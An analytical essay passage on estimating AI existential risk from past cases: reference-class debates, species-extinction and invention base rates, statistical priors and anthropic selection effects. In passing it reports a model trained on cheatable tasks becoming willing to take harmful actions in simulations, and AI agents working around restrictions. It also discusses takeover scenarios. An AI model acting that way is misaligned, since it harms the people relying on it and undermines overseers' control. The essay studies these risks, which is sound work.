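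The catalogue is a useful reply to anyone who thinks these dangers belong only in science fiction. But it gives no idea of how likely they are, because Miller chose cases in which something had gone wrong. A catalogue of plots against governments would look very different if it included failed ones, such as Guy Fawkes's. A commenter on the essay agrees that examples of successful defences would have made it stronger. Miller could have used some of his own cases, such as Napoleon, whom a coalition eventually defeated.

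### "Reference class tennis"

In a long debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how to use the past. According to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the main subject was whether AI would improve itself very suddenly. Hanson used his growth modes as the reference class. He warned that people usually reject the outside view by explaining why their own case is an exception, as investors did during the dotcom boom. He also warned that people enjoy showing off their inside knowledge.

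Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted that the outside view works for homework, where each new assignment is much like the earlier ones. If a student planned to finish each of the last three assignments about ten days early but finished only a day or two before the deadline, the student will probably finish the next one about a day before the deadline. But Yudkowsky argued that animal brains, hunting, farming and industry differ enormously from one another, and that self-improving AI would differ from all of them.

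Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's reference class by proposing a new one. Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, and taw compares it with failed prophecies. Yudkowsky would compare it with the origin of life and the point at which human design began to do some of the work of evolution. In both cases, anyone who expected the future to resemble the past would have been badly wrong. He argues that people will be able to say which class AI belonged to only after they have seen what it does, and he does not claim that his own choice is the right one.

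The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same cases. When Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed meeting aliens, Hanson thought the obvious guide was earlier contact between human societies. Yudkowsky asked why he should not extend the trend in those contacts, which had become more peaceful as technology improved, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. Averaging the same contacts gives a grim forecast instead.

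Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the debate with a statistic, and Yudkowsky agreed that he usually didn't. Hanson also thought the inside and outside views were two ends of a scale. Everyone has to describe AI in general terms, such as "a new growth mode" or "self-improving intelligence", so he proposed checking how well each description had worked in earlier predictions.

That is a fair request, and Yudkowsky's position is weak on this point. He prefers to reason about causes and draw only vague conclusions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very fast, but nobody has shown that vague causal predictions about the distant future usually come true. He is right that experiments on shopping and essays provide hardly any support for an outside view of AI, but they provide none for his alternative either.

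Picking a reference class in advance is hard even for more ordinary events. *Multitudinous outside views* discusses an index that rated how well countries would handle an epidemic. It was a poor guide to the US response to Covid-19 because it left out the ways politics could fail, and afterwards almost anyone could name a better reference class.

### Does AI escape every comparison?

Some critics say the argument for fearing AI is unfalsifiable because its defenders reject every reassuring precedent. Defenders answer that electricity, unlike AI, could not act by itself, and that a superintelligence would find a way round slow-moving institutions. Each answer might be correct, but "superintelligence" is so loosely described that defenders can always find some difference from a past case, and then no evidence from the past could ever count against the fear.

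They add that people are bad at explaining even the past. Economists still disagree about how much the internet added to economic output, despite decades of records. It should be much harder to predict from theory alone what an entirely new kind of system will do.

Defenders reply that some differences between AI and past technologies matter a great deal. Telephones and television cannot write a contract or check a set of accounts, so nobody had good reason to expect them to replace most office workers. AI can do both, so the fact that telephones and television didn't replace those workers is weak evidence about what AI will do to office work. This kind of difference is easy to check, because anyone can ask an AI to write a contract.

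Claims about dangerous behaviour can be checked too. Anthropic trained a model on tasks that allowed cheating, and the model became willing to take harmful actions in simulations. If it had stayed harmless, that would have been evidence against the fear that faulty training produces dangerous AI. It is therefore too strong to call the whole argument unfalsifiable. The criticism does apply to anyone who says AI is different without saying which difference matters or what would change their mind. It also applies to some optimists, who could call any new ability "just another tool".

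People who rely on the second species argument cannot consistently say that AI is too unusual to compare with anything, because their own argument compares it with the rise of humans. They need a reason to accept that comparison and reject the others.

### What makes a comparison good?

When comparing AI with a past case, the number of similarities matters less than whether AI shares the feature that caused the outcome. Suppose two houses on your street burned down because their boilers, both the same model, leaked gas. Both houses also had red doors. Having a red door yourself would be no reason to worry, but having the same boiler would be a reason to call an engineer.

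In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse divided the features of two cases into those they share, those they do not, and those nobody has checked yet. An analogy supports a prediction when the shared features caused the outcome in the earlier case. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha added that anyone making an analogy should state how those features led to the outcome, then look for any difference between the cases that would stop them from doing so again.

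We can apply this test to the rise of humans. People gained control by building up knowledge over generations and cooperating in large groups, and they harmed other species mainly because they wanted land and food. AI shares the first two features, since models start with much of what people have written and copies of a model could share what they learn. Nobody has been able to check whether AI will want resources on a large scale. The difference most likely to undermine the comparison is that people can shape AI's goals, whereas mammoths had no influence over what people wanted. Recent safety tests suggest that developers have some influence over those goals, but not enough to rely on. The comparison therefore gives real support to the claim that AI *could* take control, but much less to the claim that it *would*.

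Electricity is a reasonable guide to how fast some industries will adopt AI, but a poor guide to whether people will stay in control of it. Electricity spread slowly because owners had to rebuild their factories. The need for similar changes could delay AI in hospitals, though not in work that people already send by email. People stayed in control of electricity because a motor has no goals and cannot resist being turned off. AI agents, however, already choose their own steps towards a goal, and some have worked around restrictions to reach it.

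The comparisons with electricity and with the rise of humans seem to conflict, but both can be useful because they help with different questions, and it is a mistake to use only one of them for every question. Someone can use electricity to predict when hospitals will change, and the rise of humans to think about what a very capable AI could do.

The test requires people to know what caused the earlier outcome, but researchers still disagree about why humans became so powerful. Two people could apply the test carefully and still disagree about AI because one attributes human power to individual cleverness and the other to culture.

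### Why people keep disagreeing

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that much of the debate about AI is really about history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-term forecasts, while strong ones doubt that such forecasting is possible. Fisher and Severini leave aside whether the change would be good or bad.

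They identify three questions that technical knowledge alone cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or slow down. On the last question, people can disagree about the same data because the early part of an accelerating curve looks much like the early part of an S-shaped one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took many of his figures on the history of complexity from the forecaster Theodore Modis, but Kurzweil sees growth that keeps accelerating, while Modis sees the middle of an S-shaped curve that will flatten out.

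Neither kind of curve has produced reliable forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but it has since reached about 92% in the United States.

Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists have more to prove, because they need a favourable answer to all three questions. This is true of people who call the transformation inevitable, but people who only think AI could be dangerous don't need all three. An AI does not need to count as truly intelligent to cause harm. Technology as a whole doesn't have to keep accelerating either, since AI could overtake people in important abilities even if progress in farming and medicine slowed down.

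*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people to find the source of the disagreement. Half were experts worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups discussed their reasons at length, but neither moved much towards the other.

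The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The researchers expected one of the best of these to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or one percentage point out of twenty. Even a well-chosen test would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place for years.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would do severe harm, such as a large fall in population or wellbeing. So they disagreed more about how soon AI might do such harm than about whether it ever could. The sceptics also tended to expect slow change and to doubt long theoretical arguments, which the worried group gave more weight. People who differ in this way will probably choose different reference classes.

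Members of the public may not respond to the details of these arguments. AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and gave a new estimate. Initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. In the main round of 500 people, 65% did not change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it.

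The poll included a fake argument as a control. It was introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Perhaps some of them were judging whether the claim about music was true rather than whether it was a reason for fear.

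The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. One likely reason is that it told people experts put the risk at about 5%, when many people had already guessed higher. People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons, two of which offered ranges below 5%, than when they typed a number.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human failings, such as people misusing powerful tools or changing things too fast. The second species argument was in the next group, and the large impacts argument was among the weakest. But only about 45 people read each argument in the main round, so chance could explain much of this ranking.

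## What risk estimates come from counting past cases?

People who disagree about which past cases resemble AI can still count several kinds of case and see how much the resulting estimates differ. Freitas-Groff did this in 2023 for AI more capable than humans, and believed he was the first to do so. His estimates of the chance that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 0.01% to about 17%, depending on which cases he used and how he combined them, with averages of about 0.03% and 4%.

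Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and calls these figures priors, which he encourages readers to adjust using other evidence. Open Philanthropy awarded it a second prize of $37,500 in a contest with 135 entries, though Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautions that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries. The calculations are more useful than the final numbers because they show which choices make AI look safe or dangerous.

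### Two measures and six kinds of case

Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of human extinction and the share of the resources otherwise available to people that AI would control. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe because it leaves out permanent disempowerment. The resource measure is broader, since AI could control a great deal and use it for people's benefit. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe to lie somewhere between the two estimates.

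The table gives his ordinary averages for a period of fifty years.

| Past cases | What he counted | Chance of extinction | Share controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | Species lost and land taken after newcomers arrived | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats to human survival | Published estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and others | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | – | 20% |
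| Past inventions | Inventions that might have seemed threatening or world-changing | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Existing AI systems | Reported accidents and forecasts of automation | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Consumer products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | – |

"The Human Precedent" gives the most weight to new species, then to known threats, and far less to everything else. Within each class, it starts with equal weights, reduces them where two calculations nearly duplicate each other, and occasionally relies on the author's intuition. The weights between classes matter a great deal because the extinction estimate for new species is more than a thousand times that for known threats.

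Some of the classes are hardly usable, as Freitas-Groff admits. Manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production, while he puts the chance of dying from a defect in meat at about 2 in 10 billion. Both count as defect rates, so consumer products can support almost any conclusion. The record of accidents with existing AI is even less informative, because very few of the accidents killed anyone and none of the statistical curves he fitted to the deaths passed a goodness-of-fit test.

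The data on known threats is better, but asteroids, for example, do not pursue goals. Freitas-Groff therefore thinks estimates from this class are probably too low for AI that does.

### From lost mammals to a percentage

About half of all megafauna species died out after people arrived. If we treat AI as the new arrival and humans as one more species of large animal, the chance of human extinction is about 50%.

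Freitas-Groff then considers whether humans are too unusual to be the only newcomer in the calculation. All eight living species of great ape are intelligent, but as far as he knows only humans have caused other species to die out. Spreading the 50% over all eight gives an average of 6.25%, which falls to 0.11% if it is spread over about 450 species of primate. The table shows the same calculation for the mammals that may die out in the next hundred years.

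| Species lost | Humans alone | Divided among 8 great apes | Divided among 450 primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna, after people arrived | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| All mammals, projected for the next century | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Dividing by eight assumes that the arrival of AI would be like the arrival of a great ape species picked at random, and seven of the eight species have wiped out nothing. This accounts for the fact that intelligence has rarely given other animals much power. But the second species argument is about AI more capable than humans, so averaging in less capable apes, such as gorillas, understates the danger.

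Freitas-Groff recognises this problem. He thinks the human case may be a fluke, but adds that humans are also the most intelligent species, so AI could be more dangerous to humans than humans were to other animals. Dividing by 450 therefore gives a figure that is hard to defend as a main estimate. Dividing by eight is more reasonable for someone who doubts that intelligence explains human power, but the low figure then comes from that doubt rather than from the count.

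Even the undivided 50% depends on a large assumption, that humans are as easy to wipe out as the average large mammal. Humans may be harder to wipe out because they live on every continent, eat almost anything and can warn each other of danger. But an AI might be able to design a disease to kill them, a threat that mammoths never faced.

He also looked at mammals that people introduced to islands, because they arrived suddenly with abilities the local animals had never encountered. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters did not raise it. The risk depended on what the newcomer ate, which is a reason to think it would also depend on an AI's goals.

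### Converting history into computing time

The large mammals died out over tens of thousands of years, but Freitas-Groff asks what AI might do within ten or fifty. At the human pace, it would do almost nothing in that time, since *Homo sapiens* had no visible effect on other species in its first fifty years, but an AI that worked much faster might do far more.

To allow for this, he measures history by the amount of thinking done instead of the number of years. He estimates how many computations all human brains had performed by the time of the megafauna extinctions. He then uses forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of when superhuman AI will arrive and how much computing it will have done. On these figures, AI has a 24.7% chance of matching the human total at the time of the extinctions within ten years, and a 22.2% chance of matching the larger total that humans had reached by modern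 times. He treats both as certain within fifty years.

Freitas-Groff gives equal weight to the estimate based on this computing clock and an estimate based on ordinary years, which he sets at zero. The 50% estimate for megafauna therefore becomes 25% within fifty years and about 6% within ten. The version divided among eight apes falls from 6.25% to about 3% within fifty years and 0.8% within ten.

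The half-and-half split is a compromise between two guesses, and no evidence favours it over 20% or 80%. Computing is also a doubtful measure of how much harm a newcomer can do, because faster thinking barely speeds up travel, building or anything else that involves waiting.

### Nine inventions and no extinctions

Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of past inventions and picked out those he could imagine threatening human survival. He sorted them into fairly distinct categories, and his fifty-year estimate uses nine of them. None caused human extinction. Dividing zero extinctions by nine gives a risk of 0%, but nine cases without an extinction don't show that the risk is zero.

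Statisticians deal with this by adding imaginary cases to the real ones. Freitas-Groff uses a *Jeffreys prior*, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary invention that caused half an extinction. With the nine real inventions, that makes half an extinction in ten cases, or 5%. In general, after *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1), or 1/(2*n* + 2).

Other starting assumptions give very different estimates. A *uniform prior* treats every extinction rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary inventions, one of which caused extinction, so the estimate is one in eleven, or 9.1%. This method is called *Laplace's rule of succession*. Someone might instead assume that about 1% of threatening inventions would cause extinction, and give that opinion the weight of a single case. They would add one imaginary invention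 that caused a hundredth of an extinction, and get 0.1%.

None of these assumptions gives any weight to the possibility that threatening inventions can never cause extinction. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that does. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) explains it. Suppose you start with a 1 in 2 chance that such inventions can never cause extinction. After nine safe cases, that rises to 10 in 11, which leaves a 1 in 11 chance that extinction is possible. If it is possible, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 11 chance that the next invention causes it. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 1 in 121, or about 0.8%.

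| Starting assumption | Before any cases | After 9 safe inventions | After 99 safe inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 50% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Haldane's rule | 25% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Mean of 1%, weight of one case | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

More safe inventions lower every estimate, but they don't make people with different starting assumptions agree. The Jeffreys figure is fifty times the bottom row's both after nine inventions and after ninety-nine. The starting assumption would matter much less if the event had sometimes happened. If 30 inventions in 100 had each caused some lesser disaster, the Jeffreys prior would put the rate at 30.2% and the prior with a mean of 1% would put it at 29.7%.

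Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss the same difficulty in medicine. Radiologists inject patients with a substance that makes scans clearer. The old version caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new version had one. A uniform prior gives an estimated risk of about 0.6% for the new version, a Jeffreys prior gives 0.3%, and a prior based on experience with the old version gives 0.02%.

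Winkler and colleagues prefer the prior based on experience, because the other two start with even odds that the new substance harms more than half of all patients, which no doctor would believe. The Jeffreys prior, applied to inventions, likewise gives even odds that more than half of all threatening inventions wipe out humanity. Freitas-Groff suggests treating his result as an upper bound, partly because it ignores how long humans have survived. That is sensible, but an informative prior needs past data, and AI has nothing comparable to the data on thousands of patients who received an older version of the substance.

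Nine safe cases also cannot rule out a high risk. If every threatening invention had a 10% chance of causing extinction, people would still have a 39% chance of surviving all nine. Freitas-Groff calculates that each invention would need about a 40% chance of causing extinction to bring the odds of surviving all nine down to 1 in 100.

The Human Precedent bases its 5% estimate on nine categories of threatening inventions. Counting individual inventions instead lowers the estimate to 0.6%, which implies about 81 inventions. Either count requires judgment about what makes a single case, since history doesn't settle whether, for example, the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb are one case or two. A third method, which gives 6.3%, uses the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly fear to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed threatening.

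### How to average the answers

Freitas-Groff's overall averages of 0.03% and 4% differ more than a hundredfold because he averaged the same list of estimates in two ways. The 4% is an ordinary average, which the largest numbers dominate. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%. The 0.03% is a *geometric* average, found by multiplying the numbers together and taking a root, so very small numbers count heavily. The geometric average of 10% and 0.001% is about 0.1%.

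Geometric averages also work poorly when some of the numbers are at or near zero. A single zero makes the whole average zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next smallest estimate. His list of known threats includes a yearly chance of 10 to the power of −660 that the vacuum of space collapses. The geometric average of that chance and fourteen risks of one in a million would be about 1 in 10 to the power of 50.

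Which average is better depends on what the estimates represent. If you have good reason to think that one of two estimates is correct but cannot tell which, the ordinary average is better, because a 50% chance of a 10% risk is a 5% risk. The geometric average makes more sense if both estimates are noisy measurements of the same thing. Freitas-Groff's classes are closer to rival theories about what AI is like, which favours the ordinary average, and so the 4% estimate, if his weights are reasonable.

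He concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as remote, but that most of the classes do not support a chance of extinction above one half. Only the megafauna class gives a figure that high, when humans are the only newcomer.

### Why control comes out higher than extinction

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of resources AI would control range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% and 26%. The gap between these figures and the extinction figures surprised him.

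This is partly because the past contains many examples of control and none of human extinction. Humans use about half of the world's land, by one measure cited in The Human Precedent. US government spending equals about 44% of the country's economy, and corporations hold more than half of the world's assets. Several inventions have also transformed society. The Human Precedent also predicts that AI will take over a good deal of human work, based on automation forecasts from before and after ChatGPT.

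However, "control" covers very different things. One of his measures of government power is the share of people who are citizens of a country, which is 99.9%. Citizens pay taxes and obey laws, but they also vote, complain and sometimes overthrow governments. His automation forecasts treat work done by AI as controlled by AI, even if people give the instructions and keep the profits.

The averages also don't give the probability of a takeover. An expected share of 20% could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of everything, or that it has a 1 in 5 chance of controlling it all. The figure for past inventions is the probability that an invention transforms society. *The Human Precedent* uses it as if it were a share of resources, while acknowledging that the two are quite different.

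The calculation also appears to contain an error. The seven forecasts of automation in his fifty-year table all lie between 52% and 69%, but he gives their weighted average as 30.5%, which is lower than any of them. Correcting it would raise the overall estimate of 16%.

These details do not affect the conclusion that AI is more likely to gain a great deal of control than to cause extinction. Killing every human would almost certainly require enormous power, but AI could have that power and leave people alive. Freitas-Groff thinks a world in which AI confined people to Earth by force or manipulation could be about ten times as likely as extinction. This is a guess, as he has no class of past cases from which to estimate it.

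### Counting the catastrophes that did happen

Smaller catastrophes have happened often enough to count. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt (2023) combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters to find events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than ten years. He found 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. The full list, which goes back further, has eight famines, five wars and four epidemics.

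Catastrophes with ten times the death rate were generally about a tenth as common. By this pattern, an event that kills 10% of the population has about a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or 5% over 25 years. Steinhardt expected AI to add another 10 percentage points to that 5%, but he based this on his own judgement rather than the count.

The pattern cannot extend to extinction. If it did, the chance of an event that kills everyone would be 0.02% a year, and a species facing that risk would last about 5,000 years on average. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 300,000 years, so either extinction is much rarer than the pattern suggests or people have been extraordinarily lucky.

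The rate also depends on how Steinhardt defines a catastrophe. If he includes slower events and lowers the threshold to 0.1% of the population, he finds 51 catastrophes since 1500, about one every ten years. Some of the increase in recorded catastrophes over time is probably not real. The list includes more famines in later centuries even though farming improved, which suggests that later writers recorded more of them. Famines and major wars became much rarer after about 1960.

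Steinhardt says that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe by his definition, and he treats this as a reason to lower the estimate for AI. The claim is true if "caused" means that the technology killed people more or less by itself, as a reactor accident might, but it is less reassuring if contributing to a catastrophe also counts. Smallpox could not have reached the Americas in the sixteenth century without ocean-going ships, and the Second World War would have killed far fewer people without tanks and bombers. Steinhardt lists such deaths under disease and war.

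He also thinks AI is unlike most technologies because it shares features with things that have caused catastrophes. It can copy itself like a virus, and many copies could work together like an army. Comparing these features is a better guide to risk than counting past cases, since it takes into account why the catastrophes happened. But unlike a virus, which needs only another host, an AI model needs powerful computers, and their owners can switch them off if they notice what is running on them.

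### Years, people or money?

A rate also needs a unit, such as catastrophes per year or per invention. *A toy model for technological existential risk* shows how much the unit can matter. The post models inventions as balls drawn from Bostrom's urn, where a black ball means extinction, and uses Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of drawing one in the next century. If *n* draws have been safe, the chance that at least one of the next *m* is black is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

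The post tries four ways of counting draws. The last column of the table applies Haldane's rule to the same counts.

| What counts as one draw | Safe draws so far | Draws in the next century | Laplace's rule | Haldane's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| A year since about 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% | 1 in 900 |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% | 1 in 1 trillion |
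| $1 billion of economic output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 37.6 million | 90% | 1 in 4 million |

Under Laplace's rule, the estimate depends on how much inventing is still to come compared with how much has already happened. Measuring inventing by economic output gives an estimate of 90%, because the economy will produce far more in the next century than it did in the past 270 years if it grows by 2% a year. Even if the past few centuries were safe, they may have involved little inventing compared with what is still to come.

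A commenter on the post objects that Laplace's rule always predicts that an event will happen eventually, even one that has never happened. Haldane's rule avoids this, but dividing the past into smaller pieces creates more safe cases, which raises the probability it assigns to extinction being impossible. Switching the unit from billions of dollars to millions has this effect without changing the actual risk, so neither rule should settle the matter.

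Steinhardt also considered measuring history by economic growth. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so by that measure catastrophes should now be much more frequent. His list does not seem to show this, which is some evidence against the highest figures in the table. However, the list covers disasters that killed 1% of people and provides little evidence about extinction.

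*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* criticises the rule for assigning a 50% chance to an event on the first trial, and recommends choosing a lower starting figure based on similar cases or common sense. This is good advice for a new drug, but applying it to AI requires deciding which cases are similar to AI, which is the problem the counting was meant to help with.

### Later estimates

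Most of the newer estimates come from asking people for their opinions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says that AI catastrophe has no precedents or close analogies from which to calculate a probability. It cites experts' guesses that range from 0% to almost 100%. It also reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. Its own calculations are about how much risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth.

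*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to estimates based on past observations because AI extinction has no proper reference class. Freitas-Groff's exercise largely supports the objection, since the species figure falls from 50% to 0.11% when he changes the denominator. A government should not base a law on his 4% estimate. The exercise is still useful for checking extreme views, because anyone who is nearly certain of extinction or of safety has to explain why most of the reference classes lead to a different estimate.

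Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) likewise reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers AI models gave in November 2026 to a question worded as in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 10% estimate is close to many human guesses but does little to confirm them, because a model trained on what thousands of people have written about the risk would probably produce a similar number whether or not those people were right.

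## How much can so few cases show?

Estimates from past cases vary so widely partly because there are so few cases. The second species argument has one clear success, the rise of humans. The large impacts argument has a handful of cases, all from one connected history. Critics can fairly object that this is too little evidence, just as results from one patient, or from five members of the same family, would be too little to approve a drug.

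### Cases that depend on each other

Industry depended on farming, because mill workers could eat only if farmers grew more food than they needed themselves. Nuclear weapons required industry. The same species produced all three, on the same planet and after the same ice age, so they are weaker evidence than three unconnected cases would be.

In statistics, *n* cases that each have a correlation of *r* with one another contain about as much information about an average as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. Five cases with a correlation of 0.8 therefore contain about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Nobody knows the correlation between technological revolutions, but it is surely well above zero.

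The many animals that people wiped out, including mammoths, moas and thylacines, count as only one case because the same species wiped them all out. These extinctions show a lot about what humans can do, but hardly anything about how often intelligent species drive others to extinction.

Farming is a partial exception, since people in several parts of the world invented it independently. This is good evidence that it was more than a lucky accident, at least for humans after the ice age. Industrialisation, by contrast, began in Britain, and other countries copied it.

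### One success and two rules

Suppose only two rules are possible. Under rule A, the more capable agent always takes control. Under rule B, it does so one time in ten. The rise of humans was certain under rule A and had a 10% chance under rule B, so it favours rule A by 10 to 1. Someone who had considered the rules equally likely would now be 91% confident in rule A. Someone who had given rule A a 1% chance would now give it about 9%.

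These rules are only an illustration, and the result depends on which rule is compared with rule A. If the more capable agent took control half the time under rule B, one success would favour rule A by only 2 to 1.

Even that may overstate the evidence. Perhaps only a species that had taken control would have the writing, science and spare time to ask the question. If so, anyone who asked would find a success in their own past, whichever rule was true. Both rules would predict that observation equally well, so the ratio would fall to 1 and the rise of humans would not favor either rule. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody, or nobody in our position, to observe them. Similarly, if a club admitted only lottery winners, all its members would have won, however rare winning was.

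*Observer selection effects*, a text from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies the idea to evolution. Humans needed an unusually stable star, a chemical coincidence that produced cells and a long series of unlikely evolutionary steps. But every intelligent species would find similar luck in its past, so we cannot tell from our own existence whether intelligence is common.

The ratio probably doesn't fall to 1, because people could have asked the question before they controlled much. A forager 100,000 years ago might well have wondered whether clever animals usually rule the others. Suppose a third of the capable species that fail to take control still ask. Under rule B, 10 out of 100 capable species take control and ask, and 30 of the other 90 also ask. Only a quarter of the species that ask would then find a success in their past, compared with all of them under rule A, so the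 ratio would be 4 to 1.

### Clever animals that did not take over

Apes, dolphins and crows are useful cases because nobody chose them for having taken control. All are more intelligent than most of the animals around them, but none controls those animals. One clear failure refutes a rule that allows no exceptions, so rule A is false as it stands. Under rule B, the chance of three failures in a row is 73%.

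But if intelligence brings control only above some threshold, these animals no longer count as tests of the rule, and the rise of humans is again the only case that clearly supports it.

A selection effect also works in the other direction. If dolphins had taken over the planet ten million years ago, humans might never have evolved to study them. So any clever animal we find living alongside us must have failed to take over the world first. It could still have taken control of a forest or an island without preventing humans from evolving elsewhere, but the cleverest animals generally have not done even that.

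Other human species are a better test, because they were closer to any such threshold. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000, according to *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). *Homo erectus* therefore existed more than five times as long as *Homo sapiens* has so far, but never came to control the planet, and neither did Neanderthals. These cases count against the idea that a mind somewhat like ours soon leads to dominance. They are much weaker evidence about AI that is far more capable than every rival, because none of these species had such a lead over the others.

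### Nobody records their own extinction

The history of technology has a similar gap. If an invention had caused human extinction, nobody would be left to record it, so the absence of such a case from our records is less reassuring than it would be if outside observers had kept them.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post about failed predictions of doom, suggests giving more weight to warnings that many experts supported. Will Petillo, who contributed to the post, lists four: mass famine from overpopulation, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. He considers only the famine warning false, and thinks people averted or reduced the other dangers by acting on the warnings. His list is a useful reply to anyone who says such warnings are always wrong. But he compiled it from memory, and a danger can be real without being capable of ending humanity.

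A famine that kills 1% of the world's population, or even 10%, hardly affects whether historians will exist to record it. The gap in the historical record matters mainly for outcomes close to extinction, which are also the ones people most want to estimate.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this kind of gap makes natural disasters look rarer than they are. Their "anthropic shadow" is the part of the possible past we could never observe, because its disasters would have prevented us from existing.

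Their main example is a huge volcanic eruption. If 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of such an eruption over a million years, about 500 will have one. If the inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption, those on about 50 of these planets will survive, along with those on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who used that figure as their estimate would put the chance at 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

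The underestimate grows as the event becomes deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They focus mainly on asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and solar flares. Astronomers can reduce the problem for asteroids by counting those still in orbit instead of relying on craters.

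Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the problem for cosmic disasters that would destroy whole regions of space. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could stop them from forming. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 95% confidence that such disasters happen on average no more than once every 2.5 billion years.

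### Is survival evidence of safety?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. Suppose Jack lives on Earth, Jill lives safely on Mars, and both study the same record of eruptions on Earth. Jill would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she has no reason to adjust her estimate for a selection effect. Jack has essentially the same evidence about eruptions, so he should reach the same estimate.

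The example of the 1,000 planets is misleading because it starts from the true risk and works out what survivors will see, while survivors have to infer the risk from what they have seen. Where eruptions are common, survivors will have seen unusually few. But someone who has seen few eruptions probably lives where they are rare, because most planets with frequent eruptions have lost their inhabitants. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out.

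Suppose eleven of these million-year periods pass with only one eruption, and the inhabitants survive it. A 1 in 11 chance of an eruption in each period makes that history about 72 times as likely as a 1 in 2 chance does. The survivors would therefore be wrong to multiply their estimate by 5.5.

In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) makes a similar point with Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If surviving were no evidence about which gun you had, you would not mind switching guns for the next round. But a player who always switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, while one who keeps the same gun has about a 1 in 2 chance. Survival is therefore evidence that you picked the safer gun, even though you could never have observed the other outcome.

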